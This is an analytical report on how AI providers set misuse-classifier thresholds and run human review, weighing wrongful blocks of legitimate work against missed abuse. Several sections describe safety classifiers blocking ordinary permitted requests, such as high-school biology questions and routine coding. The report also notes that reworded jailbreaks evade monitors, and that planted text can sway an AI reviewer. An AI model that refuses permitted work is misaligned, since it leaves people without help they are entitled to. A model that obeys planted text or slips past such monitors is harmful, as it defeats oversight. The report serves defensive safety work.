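| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until the company can limit access to trustworthy users |
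| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though some wrong blocks will happen |

Whether searching for a flaw counts as high-risk or low-risk depends on what other companies' models can do. The company's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also takes into account what other tools can do. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious, but one that leads a model to it today would rate zero because every scanner detects it.

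The biology safeguards stayed broad until August 7, 59 days after launch, when Anthropic released an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the classifier's new rules before retraining it on them. Dual-use research questions still went to a weaker model after the update.

### Later versions and the November pause

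Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with the same biology safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company chose a wider cyber margin because the new model was better at hacking. It also reports that the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. A better classifier could explain how a wider margin came with fewer false positives. So could the card's definition of a false positive as a use the classifier isn't intended to block, which may exclude deliberate blocks inside the margin. Anthropic also began allowing all users to search source code for vulnerabilities.

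Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the difference in their scores shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The cyber safeguards had interfered with tasks that had no cyber content. Benchmark tasks may trip the safeguards more or less often than ordinary work does, but the gap is a rare public measure of the work lost to a safety margin, rather than the number of requests blocked.

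Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again says that strong cyber and biology safeguards made the general release of Fable 5.2 possible, and it directs professionals in both fields to Anthropic's verification programmes.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that this approach was no longer enough for future models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

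The quoted passage doesn't say whether the classifiers missed too much abuse, blocked too much honest work, or both. Pausing is reasonable when no threshold keeps both error rates within acceptable limits. In the imaginary set of requests, the original monitor can't keep misses to 10% and false positives to 5% at any of the three thresholds, while the better monitor meets both limits at 0.5. A provider with the original monitor has to relax one of its limits or wait for the better monitor.

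### The case for a wide margin

Anthropic defends the launch safeguards by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, that harmful and legitimate requests are hard to tell apart, and that the alternative was to release the model later.

The claim that a miss could be catastrophic is strongest in biology. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they couldn't find anywhere else. For Fable 5.1, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it assessed what they can do, not how likely anyone is to try to misuse them. But a provider can't wait for disasters to happen before it acts.

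In cybersecurity, an attack on a power grid could be catastrophic, but most of the requests that the safety margin blocks, such as scanning a public website, are far less dangerous.

Some legitimate biology requests are hard to tell apart from dangerous ones. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning an attack can describe their work in the same terms, and no threshold can separate the two requests if they are identical.

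This justifies blocking a virologist's request much better than a schoolchild's. At launch, Fable 5 blocked all 15 of the high-school biology questions that the pseudonymous tester seconds0 tried. If Anthropic could later remove about 85% of biology fallbacks while its classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use content, most of the removed blocks were probably on requests that a classifier could distinguish from harmful ones. Anthropic didn't have such a classifier in June.

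For everyday questions, then, the case for a wide margin depends on Anthropic's estimate that more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. With the broad safeguards, over 95% of sessions ran without interruption from launch, and users in the rest still got an answer from Opus 4.8. If the only options were a wide margin or a delay, most users were better off with the wide margin.

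However, a delay would also have kept the model from attackers. Releasing it with a wide margin was riskier than waiting, because someone might find a way past the classifiers. The wide margin was a compromise between safety and an earlier launch.

A third option was to launch with a narrower margin. That would have been a mistake if the June classifiers missed too many dangerous requests at a looser threshold, which seems plausible for biology. But Anthropic hasn't published miss rates at different thresholds, so outsiders can't check how much protection the wider margin added along with the extra false positives.

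### If other models give the same help

Blocking a request prevents harm only if the attacker can't get the answer elsewhere. Critics of the cyber margin can point to Anthropic's own tests, in which much weaker models reproduced everything in the Amazon report. Blocking such requests has almost no benefit, and even a small burden on honest programmers outweighs it.

Anthropic could reply that it blocks those requests mainly because its classifier can't draw the line exactly, so one that looks routine may be a disguised attempt to get something only Fable can provide. This is a good reply if such attempts are common enough to matter. The company could find out by having experts review a random sample of the requests that the margin blocks. If they found no dangerous ones among 3,000, the company could be about 95% confident that the true share was below 0.1%.

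The objection also grows stronger as other models improve. They can find more of the flaws that once only Fable could find, and Anthropic's own categories imply that it should move those searches from high-risk to low-risk. Anthropic took a step in that direction when it let all Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities. But new versions of Fable also gain abilities that other models lack, so Anthropic widened the rest of the margin at the same time.

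### If blocked defenders leave systems exposed

A monitor that wrongly blocks a security engineer wastes the engineer's time and may also prevent the engineer from finding a flaw. The flaw then stays open until someone else finds it, possibly an attacker. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when people look for vulnerabilities and disclose them responsibly, and notes that the US government agrees.

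The effect on the threshold can be large. Suppose one in every 100 wrongly blocked security requests would have helped someone find a flaw that instead goes on to cause $5,000 of damage. That adds $50 to the average cost of a false positive, raising it from $5 to $55, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The provider should now allow a request with a 0.5% chance of being abuse, which it would have blocked before.

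Anthropic replies that finding a flaw helps the people who can fix it, but malware and tools for hiding from security software help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic therefore blocks both completely, even though defenders use some of these tools. Defenders can also get help in other ways. Selected organisations can use Mythos, and enterprise customers can use Claude Security, a product based on Mythos 5.1 that scans their code and suggests repairs.

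If the fallback model, Opus 4.8, can find a flaw, a blocked defender loses little, but the block doesn't stop an attacker either. Blocking matters most for flaws that only Fable can find, where both defender and attacker have the most to gain. For those flaws, the outcome depends on who finds them first and how quickly people install the repair. Giving trusted defenders a head start is sensible if it reaches the people who maintain important software. A volunteer who maintains a widely used open-source program may have neither an enterprise contract nor a place among the selected organisations.

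The argument about defenders is weaker in biology. Programmers can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, while a new vaccine or treatment takes far longer to reach people. Faster research therefore gives less immediate protection against an attack.

### If users move to models without monitors

One argument against strict monitors is that they push risky requests to open-weight models, which no provider monitors. Some people whom Fable 5 blocks will make this switch, and the four open-weight models that answered Constantinides and Quick's question about saponin show how easy it can be.

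Honest users who move to another model create no danger, but the move burdens them and the provider, so it should count as part of the harm of a false positive. An attacker who moves to a weaker model gets less help, which is the purpose of the block, but also leaves less evidence. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, and it can't do this for requests it never receives.

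The value of a wide margin therefore depends on how much better the monitored model is than the alternatives. If it is far better, it is reasonable to lose sight of some attackers in order to deny them its help. If an attacker can do the same work with a free model, the provider loses customers and evidence about attackers for almost no benefit. A fallback reduces this problem because the user still gets an answer and has less reason to leave.

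### If a tiny chance of a huge loss justifies blocking anything

Suppose a miss could cause $1 trillion of damage and a wrong block costs $5. The expected-cost rule then gives a threshold of one in 200 billion. A question with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the disaster has an expected cost of $1,000, so under this rule the provider should block it. Nobody can show that the chance for "What is protein?" is below the threshold. The same reasoning would block every biology question, and probably most chemistry homework questions.

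Part of the answer is to count only the harm that blocking prevents. Any biology textbook explains what a protein is, so refusing to explain it doesn't make an attack less likely, however terrible the attack would be. This rules out blocking questions just because they involve basic biology. Harder cases remain, such as a detailed laboratory question whose answer is in the scientific literature but would take weeks to find.

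A provider that counts unlikely disasters should also count unlikely benefits. A one-in-a-billion chance that a biologist's question leads to a treatment worth $1 trillion has an expected value of $1,000. With guesses like these on both sides, the result depends almost entirely on which remote possibilities the provider chose to include.

A fixed limit on false positives avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the imagined loss. If the provider may flag only 0.1% of legitimate requests, it has to flag only the most suspicious ones, and a question about protein shouldn't be among them. Someone still has to choose the limit, and limiting the average rate across all users isn't enough. If virologists sent 0.05% of legitimate requests, a provider could block every request they sent and reach only half the limit. It would need a separate limit for each profession that the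 monitor affects most, probably a looser one for virologists than for programmers. If the monitor can't catch enough dangerous requests within those limits, the provider can hold the model back, as Anthropic is now doing with its newest models, until it has a better monitor.

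## Review capacity and alert fatigue

If a provider sends flags to human reviewers, the monitor is useful only when reviewers have time to read the flags and can recognise abuse in them. Alert fatigue is the common name for two problems that arise when warnings are too numerous or too often false. Flags can arrive faster than staff can review them, so some go unread. Reviewers can also become less likely to recognise a true case because nearly everything they see is harmless. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't increase the share of true cases in it.

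### How many flags a team can clear

Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day and employs 50 reviewers, each of whom clears 60 cases a day. They can review 3,000 flags a day, or 0.003% of requests. In an eight-hour shift, each reviewer has eight minutes per case, which may be enough for a short conversation but not for a long agent session.

If one request in 10,000 were abusive, the monitor from the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, would raise about 109,000 flags a day, 9,000 of them correct. The team could read fewer than 3% of these flags, and if it picked them at random, it would find about 250 of the day's 10,000 abusive requests. Reading every flag would take about 1,800 reviewers. Even a perfect monitor would raise 10,000 flags a day, more than three times what the team can read.

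Reviewing accounts instead of requests reduces the workload somewhat. If each flagged account had ten of the 109,000 flags, the team would have 10,900 cases to review, though each would take longer to read. At this scale, software still has to make most of the decisions, which is presumably one reason OpenAI puts risky accounts through a deeper automated review and passes only some of them to a person.

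Reviewers can also make the wrong decision about flags they read. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed real alarms to 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. The employees made the correct decision in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. If misuse reviewers were right 83% of the time about both abusive and legitimate requests, then among 3,000 flags with a precision of 8%, they would confirm about 206 abusive requests and about 468 legitimate ones as misuse. Roughly 70% of the confirmed cases would be legitimate.

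### A fixed threshold or the most suspicious cases

With a fixed threshold, the number of flags rises and falls with traffic, while the number of reviewers stays about the same. Shen and Kurshan (2020), in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, report that when a bank's threshold is too low for current conditions, the bank drops the alerts its team can't reach, including some that are real fraud. In busy periods, the dropped alerts can amount to well over 30% of the team's capacity.

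A provider could instead rank each day's cases by score and review the top 3,000. This always fills the reviewers' time, but the score a case needs to be reviewed changes from day to day. When a new jailbreak spreads, the 3,001st case may be very suspicious and still go unread. On a quiet Sunday, reviewers may work through cases that are almost certainly harmless and wrongly confirm a few as misuse.

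It makes sense to combine the two approaches by ranking the cases and stopping where review is no longer worth its cost. If a review costs $5, catching a case of abuse prevents $5,000 of harm, and reviewers make no mistakes, then any case with more than a 0.1% chance of being abuse is worth reviewing. The same calculation applies to hiring. If the unread cases each have a 1% chance of being abuse, an extra reviewer who clears 60 a day would prevent about $3,000 of harm a day at a cost of $300.

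Ranking a whole day's cases also means waiting until the day ends, which is too late for a user who needs an answer sooner. Shen and Kurshan instead had software choose a new threshold every hour, based partly on how much of the day's capacity the team had already used. They tested this on 724,000 card transactions from 2016 and found that it reduced fraud losses compared with fixed thresholds.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates a more urgent version of the problem. Pix is Brazil's instant payment system, and completed transfers are irreversible. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, the transfer goes through if no analyst reaches it in time.

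The researchers compared several rules for deciding which transfers to hold. A fixed rule sent transfers above one score to analysts and blocked those above a higher score without review. A queue-aware rule raised the score needed for review as the queue grew, and left all blocking to the analysts. Each loss figure below is an average over 20 simulated runs.

| | Six analysts | Three analysts |
|---|---|---|
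| Fixed rule: alerts that expired unread | 2% | 77% |
| Queue-aware rule: alerts that expired unread | 1% | 12% |
| Fixed rule: share of victims' money lost | 12% | 32% |
| Queue-aware rule: share of victims' money lost | 22% | 31% |

With six analysts, the fixed rule was clearly better because it stopped the most suspicious transfers without using any of the analysts' time. With three, the two rules lost about the same amount. An early set of runs suggested that the queue-aware rule would be better with four analysts, but ten new runs didn't confirm this. The simulation shows that a rule that works well with a full team can lose its advantage when half the team is missing, but it doesn't show that adjusting to the queue is always better.

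Rescheduling analysts was the cheapest improvement. With the same total hours, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired unread when staffing was spread evenly over the day, and 2% did when it followed the pattern of transfers. An AI provider with users around the world may have a flatter daily pattern, but it could still schedule reviewers for the hours when flags peak.

These results depend on assumptions about the analysts. Zeimarani and colleagues had no public data on how quickly or accurately analysts work, so they assumed a median of six minutes per case and a 3% chance of wrongly refusing an honest transfer. Even at that error rate, analysts made 361 of the 404 wrong refusals under the fixed rule over 20 days with a full team.

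The simulation also suggests that a surge of abuse could badly affect a review team. When fraud became five times as common and the team and the rules' settings stayed the same, no rule stopped more than 16% of the victims' money at the first transfer. An attacker could create a similar surge by flooding an AI provider's queue with harmless decoys. If unread flags expire, as they do in Pix, the real attack may get through with the decoys. If the provider keeps unread requests blocked, honest users have to wait for the backlog to clear.

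### Reviewers who rarely see a true case

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, where someone looks for an object in a picture. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated baggage in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

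The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. About 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. But they would presumably take more care with what they believed were real patients, so motivation is a less likely explanation for the higher miss rate in the clinic.

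Misuse reviewers see only flagged cases, so the relevant share for them is the monitor's precision. Lowering the threshold usually reduces precision, so it can make reviewers miss more of the flagged abuse. Suppose a provider lowers its threshold and raises the monitor's recall from 80% to 90%, but precision falls from 50% to 1%. If the reviewers' miss rate changed as the radiologists' did, they would recognise 88% of the flagged abuse before the change and 70% after it. The change would annoy many more honest users, and the share of all abuse caught by the monitor and reviewers together would fall from about 70% to 63%.

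*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets became rare, people remained about as good at telling them from harmless items but wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. Professionals did this about as much as novices. In effect, each reviewer applies a personal threshold on top of the monitor's and raises it as true cases become rarer.

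The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Misuse reviewers seldom find out, so they may be less affected than people in many of the experiments. In some classification tasks without feedback, people have even done the reverse, broadening their idea of a category as examples of it became scarce. A reviewer who almost never sees a real attempt to build a weapon might start to mistake ordinary virology for one, which would burden honest users.

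I would expect some version of the effect in misuse review, but its size is anyone's guess.

Reading a conversation differs from searching a picture, and few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1%. Caruso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

A provider can make true cases more common by planting known examples of abuse in the queue. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for a T among Ls. The students found more of the Ts in 250 ordinary searches when the researchers mixed in 50 extra searches that each contained a T, and told them afterwards where it had been. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planted cases would also let a provider measure how much abuse its reviewers miss. But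 in a follow-up experiment with two kinds of target, the improvement in detection depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, so planting old jailbreaks may not help reviewers recognise a new one.

### What security analysts say about false alarms

Security analysts do a job much closer to misuse review. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. Some survey respondents worked in teams of fewer than 20 analysts that received over 100,000 alerts a day, or more than 5,000 per analyst.

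The figure in the title of "99% False Positives", a study of security analysts, is one analyst's estimate. One survey participant also said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, but another said 50 in 200 were. The study concluded that most of the 99% were "benign triggers", in which the rule works as intended but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold drop tables, a type of folding table, and each sale set off an alarm because the words "drop table" also appear in a common attack on databases. A virologist who sets off a biology classifier is in a similar position. A more accurate classifier may not help, but a reviewer who knows who the customer is can close the case quickly.

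Alahmadi and colleagues warn that too many alarms lead to desensitisation and mistrust. They describe the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, whose security software detected the attackers' malware. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. The researchers say security teams commonly turn off such features because they don't trust their tools enough to risk disrupting the business.

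This is weaker evidence than an experiment. The interviews record what analysts believe about false alarms but don't measure how many attacks they miss because of them, and nobody can be sure why the Minneapolis team ignored the alarm. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts didn't consider false positives a major problem.

### How fines can make reports less informative

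The incentives of whoever sends the reports can also cause overload. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models this for banks that report suspected money laundering to the government.

In the model, a bank pays to examine a transfer and gets an imperfect signal of whether the money is being laundered. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed, not how suspicious the bank was, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

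The bank therefore reports a transfer whenever the expected fine for staying silent exceeds the cost of a report:

chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of a report

Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A transfer that looks suspicious then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one that looks innocent has a 0.11% chance. A report costs $50, and the government has a 1% chance of uncovering laundering in a transfer that nobody reported.

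If the fine is very low, the bank saves money by not examining transfers. With a moderate fine, it examines them and reports the suspicious ones. But once the fine exceeds about $4.5 million, the bank saves money by reporting every transfer, even those that look innocent. The chance that a reported transfer is laundering then falls from 8.3% to 1%, the same as for a transfer picked at random.

The government has to spread its investigators over all of these reports. With the costs implied by these numbers, it would uncover 74% of the laundering among suspicious transfers under a moderate fine, but only 9% under the excessive one, whether or not a transfer was suspicious. The share of all laundering that it prosecutes would fall from 67% to 9%, the same as if banks reported nothing. Society would be worse off than with no fines, because the banks would still be paying to examine transfers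 and write reports.

Surprisingly, the model implies that the government should lower the fine when laundering does more harm. The government investigates more harmful laundering harder, which already raises the bank's chance of a fine, and a lower fine keeps the bank from reporting everything. Takáts also suggests a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, since every extra report makes the others less useful. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole.

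US figures from the time fit the model. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network complained that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. These trends don't prove that the extra reports caused the decline in prosecutions, because prosecutors' priorities may have changed, especially after the attacks of September 2001.

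Evidence from Italy is less discouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared inspected banks, before and after their inspections, with banks that hadn't been inspected. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones. This result is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that some pressure improves reporting. It suggests that the Italian inspections hadn't reached the point where more pressure makes reports worse.

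Governments have also tried to reduce useless reports by giving banks more room to judge what is suspicious. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) describes this move from a rule-based approach to a risk-based one in the United States and Europe. Takáts's model suggests that more room for judgement won't stop a bank from reporting too much if it still faces a large fine for each missed case and none for a useless report.

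### Whether liability for missed AI misuse would do the same

Takáts's argument would apply almost unchanged to a law that required AI providers to report suspected misuse to a government agency and fined them only for failing to report it. Providers would send the agency many weak cases, and its investigators would have trouble finding the strong ones. A provider could give investigators more information by attaching the whole conversation, but someone would still have to read it.

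Liability for the harm itself would work differently, because a provider can block a request without telling anyone. The provider's safest response would be to lower the threshold, which would burden honest users instead of investigators. Something like this happened in June 2026. After a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards led to export controls, Anthropic introduced a classifier that wrongly flagged more routine coding. The government had reacted to a miss, and no comparable penalty applied to the extra false positives.

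AI providers lose customers when they block too much, which acts a little like Takáts's reporting fee and is a reason to expect less overreaction than in banking. But this pressure is weak where users can't easily leave. Some liability would probably help, since providers now bear little of the harm that misuse does to outsiders. It is difficult, though, to set liability high enough that providers take misses seriously but not so high that they block anything doubtful.

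A regulator could penalise an AI provider for running a poor monitor rather than for each miss. In US banking, a similar approach still gives banks a reason to report everything. Regulators formally fine banks for lacking proper procedures, but Takáts notes that in practice they test those procedures by whether the bank reported what later turned out to be suspicious. To avoid this, a regulator could judge an AI provider on its monitor's error rates in tests, including the false-positive rate among professionals such as virologists.

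The same incentives can arise inside a company. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts who monitor systems for paying customers tend to pass along too many alarms because they fear fines or looking incompetent. A misuse reviewer whose managers investigate every missed case but no wrongful bans will probably also pass along too many.

### AI models as the first reviewers

Using a language model for the first review could largely remove the limit on review capacity. If a model could review a flag for two cents, reviewing all 109,000 daily flags would cost about $2,200. The 1,800 people needed to do the same work would cost $540,000 at $300 a day each.

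Security teams already use AI in several ways. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies and sorts the methods into filtering alerts, ranking them, linking related ones, and using generative AI to add context. Some systems also make decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, which imitates analysts' past actions, closes harmless alerts automatically and escalates critical ones. But *REFINE* (2026) cites research in which analysts used language models mainly to understand alerts, not to decide how to respond.

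A model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the monitor. If it performed like the second monitor in the earlier example, which had a precision of 89%, it would pass on about 9,100 cases a day. That is still three times what the 50 reviewers can handle, but the provider could act on the clearest cases automatically. If the model instead repeated half of the monitor's false positives, it would wrongly confirm 50,000 legitimate requests, and only 14% of the cases it passed on would be abuse.

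A provider can reduce this overlap by giving the reviewing model information that the monitor lacked, such as the rest of the session or the customer's profession. It could measure the overlap by asking people to judge a random sample of flags without seeing the model's verdict. Neither human nor AI reviewers can correct the monitor's misses, because requests that aren't flagged never reach the review queue.

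A model that imitates past decisions can also repeat mistakes caused by fatigue. If tired analysts closed real attacks as harmless, the model will learn to close similar ones, at any hour and in any number. Attackers can also include text in a conversation intended to make the reviewing model treat their work as authorised.

Once the model had sorted the queue, 89% of the cases reaching human reviewers would involve abuse. Reviewers should miss less abuse than in an unsorted queue, but the low-prevalence research suggests they would also be more likely to see it where there was none. An innocent user flagged by both systems might then have little chance of a fair review. Hiding the model's verdict and mixing some cases it had closed into the queue would give reviewers less reason to assume guilt.

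Reading some of the flags the model closes would also show what it misses. In the example with independent mistakes, the model closes about 99,900 flags a day, 900 of them abusive. If the team spent a tenth of its time reading 300 of these a day, chosen at random, it would find about three abusive requests a day on average. One day's sample would give only a rough estimate, but a month's samples would contain about 80 abusive requests, enough to tell whether the model was missing hundreds a day or thousands.

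## Drift, and why a monitor cannot see its own mistakes

A provider chooses a threshold based on past traffic, but the traffic then changes, which engineers call drift. Drift can double the number of honest users a monitor interrupts, or halve the abuse it catches, even if the threshold stays the same. The provider will probably notice the extra interruptions, because flags pile up and users complain, but it may not notice the missed abuse.

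### Three changes that spoil a threshold

Legitimate use of a service can change. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when honest online shoppers began to behave differently for reasons unrelated to fraud. An AI monitor faces the same problem when a new model attracts new users. For example, a model that is much better at finding software flaws will attract security engineers, whose honest questions resemble attacks. The Gemini probe described earlier wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of look-alikes. If look-alikes grew from 1% to 10% of legitimate requests, the probe's overall false-positive rate would rise from about 0.8% to 1.3%.

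Abuse can also become more or less common. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied more than 75 million online card payments in Europe. They measured precision as the share of each day's 100 most suspicious cards that had really suffered fraud. It peaked in February 2015, the month with the most defrauded cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest. An AI provider might see a similar peak when a working jailbreak spreads on a forum. If the abuse was of a familiar kind, the monitor's recall and false-positive rate would stay the same, but its calibrated scores would become too low. If abuse became ten times as common, a request scored at 0.1% would have almost a 1% chance of being abuse.

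Finally, abuse can change. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the payment company's fraud monitor, reports that fraud shifted from mostly stolen-card purchases to a mix that included more card testing, in which criminals try out many cards at high speed. People misusing AI likewise reword requests that a monitor has blocked. The same request can also become more dangerous when a new model is released. A weak model asked to find a flaw in a program may do no harm because it will fail, but a stronger one may find a flaw that nobody knew about.

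The table applies each change to the earlier example, in which a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate screens a million requests, 100 of them abusive.

| | Flags | Share of flags that are correct | Abuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 1,090 | 8% | 10 |
| New honest users double the false-positive rate | 2,090 | 4% | 10 |
| Abuse becomes twice as common | 1,180 | 15% | 20 |
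| Reworded abuse halves recall | 1,045 | 4% | 55 |

When attackers change their wording, misses rise more than fivefold, but the number of flags falls by only 4%, which could easily be chance. A provider that tracks only the number of flags will overlook the most harmful of these changes.

Honest users and attackers often change their behaviour at different speeds. Tax and colleagues, who work at Booking.com, explain that a change to a website alters honest users' behaviour at once, while fraudsters tend to shift gradually towards whatever gets through. Fraudsters also occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the monitor still catches them, so a provider shouldn't drop an attack from its tests just because it has become rare. AI misuse may change more abruptly than card fraud, since one person can post a jailbreak for thousands of others to copy.

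A company can also cause drift by changing another of its safeguards. When a shop improves the monitor that checks logins, different fraudsters reach the one that checks payments. Similarly, if a new model refuses more of the crude requests, the misuse monitor that reads its answers will get fewer easy cases, and its recall on the remaining ones may be lower.

### Thresholds that did not transfer

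A threshold can fail without any time passing if the provider chose it on different traffic. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. At the same thresholds, they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. With 10,000 prompts, chance would explain a difference of only about 0.2 percentage points. Some of the extra flags may have been correct, if more abusive prompts had slipped into the second collection, but the more likely explanation is that the two collections contain different kinds of conversation.

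At those rates, a provider that expected 10,000 wrong flags a day from a million legitimate requests would get between 20,000 and 36,000, too many for a review team sized to handle 10,000.

The actual false-positive rate can also fall below the target. Pramod and colleagues aimed for a 10% rate with a threshold chosen on separate data, and for one monitor the actual rate was 1.3%. A lower rate means fewer honest users are flagged, but the monitor is probably missing abuse that it could have caught within the 10% target. Their monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and average a few ratings, so many sessions may have nearly the same score. A small shift in scores could then move many sessions across the threshold.

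Karne also found that recall was lowest on the requests that the model would answer.

Anthropic's classifiers likewise refused a smaller share of live traffic than the 0.1% limit set for them on WildChat. These results suggest treating a threshold set on a public dataset as a first guess that could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

### Late labels and missing ones

To correct a threshold, a company needs labels, which are records of whether each case was abuse. Card companies get many of theirs from disputes, which can be slow to arrive. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud monitor, Manapat allows 60 days for them to come in. If Stripe built a new monitor on December 31, it would train and test the monitor on payments made up to the end of October, so the test results would be two months out of date when the monitor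 went live. Stripe later cut its model's training time to under two hours, but it still has to wait for cardholders to notice and dispute charges.

Blocked payments never produce a dispute, which makes it harder to assess the current monitor and to train the next one. In Manapat's example, a company builds a second monitor a year after the first, using the same method and the same amount of data, and it performs much worse. Manapat says the main reason is that the first monitor had blocked the most obvious fraud all year, so the second had few examples of it to learn from. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat says this isn't the main reason for the decline.

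Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied how to learn from labels that are late or incomplete. In their experiments, investigators phone the holders of 100 suspicious cards a day. The calls produce labels quickly, but only for cards the monitor already suspected. Labels for all other payments arrive a week or two later, when the company has received disputes and assumes the undisputed payments were honest.

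The researchers trained one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed ones, then averaged their scores. This produced more precise alerts than training a single classifier on all the labels, because the many old labels no longer outweighed the few recent ones. To test each method under sudden drift, the researchers joined payments from non-consecutive months. After the jump in time, precision fell by 12.5% for a classifier trained only on delayed labels and by 7.7% for the combined one.

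The classifier trained only on investigators' labels was good at picking the most suspicious cards but by far the worst at ranking payments in general, because its training data included hardly any ordinary purchases. The researchers tried to correct this with importance weighting, which gives more weight to underrepresented kinds of cases in the training data. This made the alerts less precise, because investigators had checked the payments that looked like fraud, and the correction therefore gave the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraudulent. The same correction worked when the researchers instead drew labels at random from payments above €500.

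An AI provider's reviewers label flagged conversations much as fraud investigators label flagged purchases, but the provider has no equivalent of cardholder disputes to reveal what the monitor missed. Reviewers also can't settle most cases by asking the user, because an attacker will claim to be a researcher, whereas a cardholder has good reason to say truthfully whether a purchase was theirs.

### Releasing a random share of blocked payments

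To get the missing labels, Stripe lets through a small, random share of the payments it would otherwise block and waits to see which ones cardholders dispute. It weights each released payment by 1/p, where p was the payment's probability of release, to account for similar payments that stayed blocked. A payment with a 5% chance of release therefore counts as 20 payments.

Let W be the sum of 1/p over the released payments that turn out to be honest, and let N be the number of honest payments that scored below the threshold. Then:

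estimated false-positive rate = W / (W + N)

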